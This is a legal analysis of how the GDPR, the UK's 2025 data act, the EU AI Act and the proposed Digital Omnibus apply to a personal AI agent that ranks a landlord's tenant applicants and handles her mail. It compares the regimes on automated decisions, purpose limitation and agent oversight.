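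Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The Working Party accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist, but Anna could read 80 emails in an evening, so the contract exception probably does not cover her. Consent is not freely given if an applicant who refuses it loses the chance of the flat. Even where an exception applies, a controller generally may not base the decision on sensitive data without explicit consent. An applicant who asks about a lift because they use a wheelchair has given the agent health data, and it is hard to be sure that the agent did not use it in the ranking.

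The translator can also ask Anna for an explanation. In February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU held that the customer who was refused a phone contract was entitled to learn the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, but telling people how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

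Anna cannot rely on the agent's explanation of its reasons because, as Reed and colleagues also warn, it may be plausible but untrue. She could correct the translator's income and run the ranking again, but the model may rank even unchanged emails differently the second time. She would do better to write down her criteria, have the agent extract the figures and let ordinary software apply the criteria. She could also let the agent send invitations but read every application it would refuse, since only the refused applicants are likely to need Article 22's protection.

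### Sending, deleting and buying

Article 22 comes from a 1978 French law and suits decisions such as credit refusals, in which software evaluates a person and somebody acts on the result. But much of what a personal agent does affects people without deciding anything about them.

| What the agent does without approval | Does Article 22 cover it? | Which other rules may apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses an applicant | Probably | Fairness and accuracy |
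| Files an applicant's email as spam | Arguably, because the applicant loses the flat all the same | Fairness and accuracy |
| Cancels a self-employed cleaner's contract | Yes, because this has a legal effect on the cleaner | Contract law |
| Forwards a friend's medical news to a stranger | No, because the agent decides nothing about the friend | Security and breach notification, unless the household exemption applies |
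| Deletes a tenant's report of a broken boiler | Usually not, unless the deletion amounts to refusing the repair | Security, and the landlord's duties to the tenant |
| Buys Anna a train ticket | No, because it mainly affects Anna, who asked for it | Contract and consumer law |

Article 22 applies to the lost flat but not to the leaked diagnosis, even though a leak can do more lasting harm. For the leak, the GDPR relies on Anna's general duties to have a legal basis and keep data secure. Those duties may require her to have a person check the data before the agent sends it, but the GDPR does not state this explicitly.

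Agents also spread a decision over many small steps. If Anna's agent saves a note that the translator has an "unstable income", the note alone changes nothing. Six months later, the agent may read it again and leave the translator off the list for another flat. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, creating the note could be part of an automated decision if the later refusal draws strongly on it. But the translator would have to know that the note exists to make that argument.

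### Looser rules in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 5, 2026. A controller may now make significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal bases, including legitimate interests, but it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

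If Anna's flat were in Leeds, she could therefore let the agent refuse the 70 applicants, as long as each refusal explained how to ask for a person to review it. She would have to read an application herself only if the applicant asked. The change moves the human check from before the decision to after it, so by the time the translator asks for a review, the flat may have gone to somebody else.

The prohibition still largely applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data. This matters for an agent that reads free text, because people mention their health, faith or partner in ordinary emails. Anna would have to keep such details out of the ranking, which is harder than deleting a column from a spreadsheet.

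In the UK, a decision counts as automated if no human had "meaningful involvement" in it. Controllers must consider how far profiling contributed to the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. British courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments but do not have to follow them, because both date from after 2020.

### An instruction as broad as "deal with my mail"

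Purpose limitation, the Article 5 rule that ties data to specified purposes, could restrict the steps that Article 22 does not cover, because it applies to every use of personal data. The Article 29 Working Party said in a 2013 opinion that a purpose must be detailed enough to show what processing it includes and excludes. Phrases such as "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" or "future research" are usually too vague without more detail. The instruction "Deal with my mail" is also too vague, because hardly any use of a mailbox is clearly outside it.

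However, Anna does not have to predict every step. Under the opinion, an overall purpose can cover several related operations, but not remotely related ones. "Answer enquiries about the flat, arrange viewings and choose a tenant" would probably be specific enough, since applicants could tell that it does not include sending them advertisements. The purpose also does not have to match the instruction word for word. Anna can type "deal with my mail" every morning if a written purpose and the agent's settings already limit what that instruction allows.

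When the agent chooses a step that nobody planned, the legal question is whether the purpose has changed. If the agent is helping to choose a tenant, opening the calendar to arrange a viewing serves that existing purpose. So does searching the web for an applicant's employer, though the search may collect more data than the choice requires. Searching the applications for people who might need an accountant serves a new purpose.

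A new purpose is lawful if the person consents, a law permits it or it is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility: the link between the purposes, the context in which the controller collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption. Keeping an applicant's details for a similar flat next month might be compatible, particularly if the applicant would expect it, but using them to find accounting clients almost certainly would not be.

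The compatibility test also applies to technical steps. After a server fault, the Hungarian internet and television provider Digi copied customers' data into a test database and forgot to delete the copy. The CJEU held in October 2022 (C-77/21) that testing and correcting errors could be compatible with the original purpose of serving those customers, but that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests required. By analogy, the temporary notes an agent makes while arranging a viewing are probably lawful, but may become unlawful if they stay in its memory for years.

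The UK's 2025 Act keeps a similar compatibility test and adds a list of purposes that always count as compatible, such as detecting crime. None of those purposes would cover Anna's agent looking for clients among people who wanted a flat.

### Whether the law fits agents

Someone still has to apply the compatibility test while the agent is working. Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen (2026), in *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws*, argue that the law fails at this point. The GDPR assumes that a human controller decides in advance what data to collect, how to use it and when to delete it. But an agent has to work out its own intermediate steps to be useful. Fenwick and colleagues conclude that purposes declared beforehand risk becoming a legal fiction.

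Their most persuasive example is an agent connected to a fitness tracker. It begins by counting steps and later infers burnout or a heart condition, which neither the developer nor the user could have predicted. The agent can't pause mid-task to carry out an Article 6(4) assessment. They also think the distinction between personal and non-personal data no longer holds, because an agent combines apparently anonymous details until they reveal something about a person.

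The usual reply, as Fenwick and colleagues report, is weak because it relies on the controller declaring a broad operational objective at the outset, and an objective broad enough to cover everything an agent might do is too vague under the 2013 opinion. A better reply is that the GDPR already covers the fitness tracker example. A heart condition is health data, so inferring one is unlawful unless an Article 9 exception applies, whether or not anyone foresaw the inference. The law is clear enough here, but nobody may notice the inference in time to stop it.

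The opposing view is that an agent's unpredictability does not affect who is responsible for its acts. Reed and colleagues argue this well, although they think the law must change. The GDPR requires controllers to achieve outcomes, such as lawful and fair processing, and to be able to prove that they have done so. A controller that lets an agent choose its own steps has made a decision about the purposes and means of processing, so it has no basis for disowning the agent's acts.

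Reed and colleagues support this with past enforcement cases. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, and the Dutch regulator rejected this defence. In December 2021 the regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, including in the risk model. Reed and colleagues also cite the actions against ChatGPT and Clearview, but these are weaker precedents because people at both companies had chosen to collect the data. The Dutch case is also limited as a precedent, because the system only scored applications and did not choose its own steps.

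The main objection is that responsibility takes effect only after the harm. Holding Anna responsible for the mistake does not get the translator the flat, and authorities can fine her only if she was at fault. Reed and colleagues themselves raise two further problems. The developer knows the model's weaknesses and the user knows the task, but nobody in the supply chain knows both. Careful monitoring also produces evidence that a firm knew about a problem, which gives firms a reason not to monitor carefully.

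They therefore want regulators to regulate suppliers as well as users, and to supervise agents while they run, probably with the help of other AI systems. For duties of reasonable care, they suggest that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Under that test, Anna would have to ask whether a competent human assistant would have misread the translator's income.

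On a third view, knowing who is responsible for an action doesn't show whether it was authorised, proportionate or reversible. To address this, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into four parts: the data it may open, what it may infer, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access control covers only the data. They want organisations to check the other three when the agent acts, and to keep a record from the source data to the effect.

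In choosing a tenant for the flat, Anna could let the agent open applicants' emails, infer their income but not their health, use her mail and calendar, and send invitations but not refusals. The translator would then still be under consideration, because the agent could not have sent a refusal based on its mistake. A landlord who only accepted responsibility for everything the agent did would not have prevented that refusal.

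One reply is that the GDPR already requires much of this. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, and Reed and colleagues conclude that a controller must therefore restrict an agent's scope by technical means, not just review its decisions afterwards. On that reading, dividing up an agent's authority is a way to comply with the GDPR, and the law needs no new principle. This approach has limits, because controlling what an agent infers is much harder than blocking its access to a tool, and fixed permissions cannot capture every difference in context.

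The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Fenwick and colleagues also recommend checks while the agent runs, although they want to rethink the legal principles as well. For organisations, the argument from responsibility is legally stronger, because the GDPR does not excuse a controller whose software behaves unexpectedly. But Article 25 is general, and no regulator has yet set binding limits on what an agent may do without approval, so each controller has to set its own. Fenwick and colleagues also suggest keeping data on users' own devices where feasible, but this would protect correspondents less. It keeps their messages away from large companies, but an agent run at home is the hardest kind for a regulator to reach.

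### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates some AI systems directly, and its strictest rules, which apply to high-risk uses, come closer to limiting autonomy than anything in the GDPR. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use such a system must appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. People affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation even if a human made the final decision using the system's output. Article 22 of the GDPR would not guarantee them an explanation in that case.

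The EU has postponed these rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval of the changes in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on June 29. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the postponement has been in force since July.

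| Date | Rules that apply from then | Relevance to a personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation and social scoring | Rarely relevant to sorting mail |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | The model the agent calls |
| August 2, 2026 | Duty to make clear that people are dealing with an AI | Emails the agent writes to other people |
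| December 2, 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | An agent that screens job applicants |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Almost none |

The list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not choosing tenants. An agent that estimates whether applicants can pay their rent might therefore be covered, though Anna could argue that checking income for a flat is not credit scoring. The agent would more clearly be covered if she had it rank applicants for a job.

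Classification also depends on what the provider intended the system for, so a general-purpose agent is not high-risk merely because somebody could use it for recruitment. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, however, a user who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. From December 2027, a small firm that tells its mail agent to shortlist job applicants could become responsible for technical documentation and risk management, which few firms would expect from a single instruction.

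The Act does not cover most of what a personal agent does. It has no general rule on which emails an agent may read, send or delete, and its duties on users exclude personal, non-professional activity. Model providers must supply documentation to companies that build on their models, but Reed and colleagues note that this information is generic because the provider cannot predict each use. They also criticise the Act's detailed procedures, because a regulator can check that they were followed without learning whether the system is safe. The Act also gives Anna's friend no right to compensation for a leak, so the friend would still depend on the GDPR or national civil law.

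### The Digital Omnibus

The postponement was one half of the Digital Omnibus, and the other half, which would amend the GDPR, is not yet law. The member states agreed on their position in October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate a final text. Parliament may need the time, because its camps were still far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 amendments that Parliament's members had tabled on the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules.

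The Commission's proposal contains five changes that matter for agents:

| Subject | GDPR today | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach notices | Notify the regulator within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely | Notify within 96 hours, and only if a high risk is likely |
| DPIAs | Each country has its own list of processing that needs one | Common EU lists and a common template |
| Automated decisions | Allowed for a contract only if necessary | "Necessary" even if a human could have made the decision |
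| Personal data | Information about an identifiable person | Not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person |
| AI | No special rule | Legitimate interests can cover developing and operating AI |

Under the proposed change to the rules on automated decisions, Anna could no longer lose the contract exception merely because she had time to read 80 emails. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' first draft dropped both this change and the new definition of personal data.

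The October position keeps the current definition but adds an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names. Cornelißen explains that such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people it describes. Companies that process it on someone else's behalf would always remain under the GDPR, so a model provider that only answers Anna's calls could not avoid its duties by having her remove the names first. Removing names often fails to hide people anyway. For example, an email about a scan on Thursday may identify the friend to anyone who knows their diary.

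The member states also accept the higher threshold and the 96-hour deadline for breach notices. Anna would still have to report the theft of the carpenter's bank details, but probably not an invoice summary sent to the wrong client. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported this change in February. It would spare small firms some paperwork, but a regulator that hears only about the worst leaks may take longer to notice that one agent product keeps making the same small mistake.

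The AI clause is the most disputed. In September, noyb called a leaked draft "digital expropriation" because it thought companies could use almost any personal data in the context of AI. It also complained that the Commission had used a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights. noyb repeated the charge of expropriation after the October vote. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but hardly for noyb's reasons. Cornelißen reports that Germany mainly wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, and noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI clause.

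On Cornelißen's reading of the October text, noyb's description is exaggerated. A company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people whose data it uses, and people could object to any AI processing, whatever its legal basis. The exception for sensitive data would cover only data that remained in training material incidentally. Many companies already rely on legitimate interests to train AI, so the clause would partly confirm existing practice. The EDPB and the Supervisor thought the clause unnecessary for much the same reason.

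Supporters of the package say it makes the rules easier to follow. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, quotes the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, as saying simplification "does not mean lowering standards or weakening protections". His claim is easiest to defend for the common DPIA lists, which would save firms operating in several countries from checking each national list. The Commission's definition of personal data is harder to reconcile with it. White reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

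Some supporters of reform think the member states have cut too much. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized an earlier draft for moving much of the substance into recitals and EDPB guidance and removing the AI clause. The clause was back by September, so the text could easily change again before it becomes law.

If the clause survives, it will matter for agents because it covers operating an AI system as well as training one. The provider of a hosted agent could more easily show a legitimate interest in reading a friend's email, but it would still have to show that the reading was necessary and fair to the friend. The provider could also cite the clause to dispute the Irish regulator's view that training on private messages is unlawful. noyb is right that the clause would affect people who have never been an AI company's customers.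 They could object, but Anna's friend, for example, would first have to find out that an agent had read the message.
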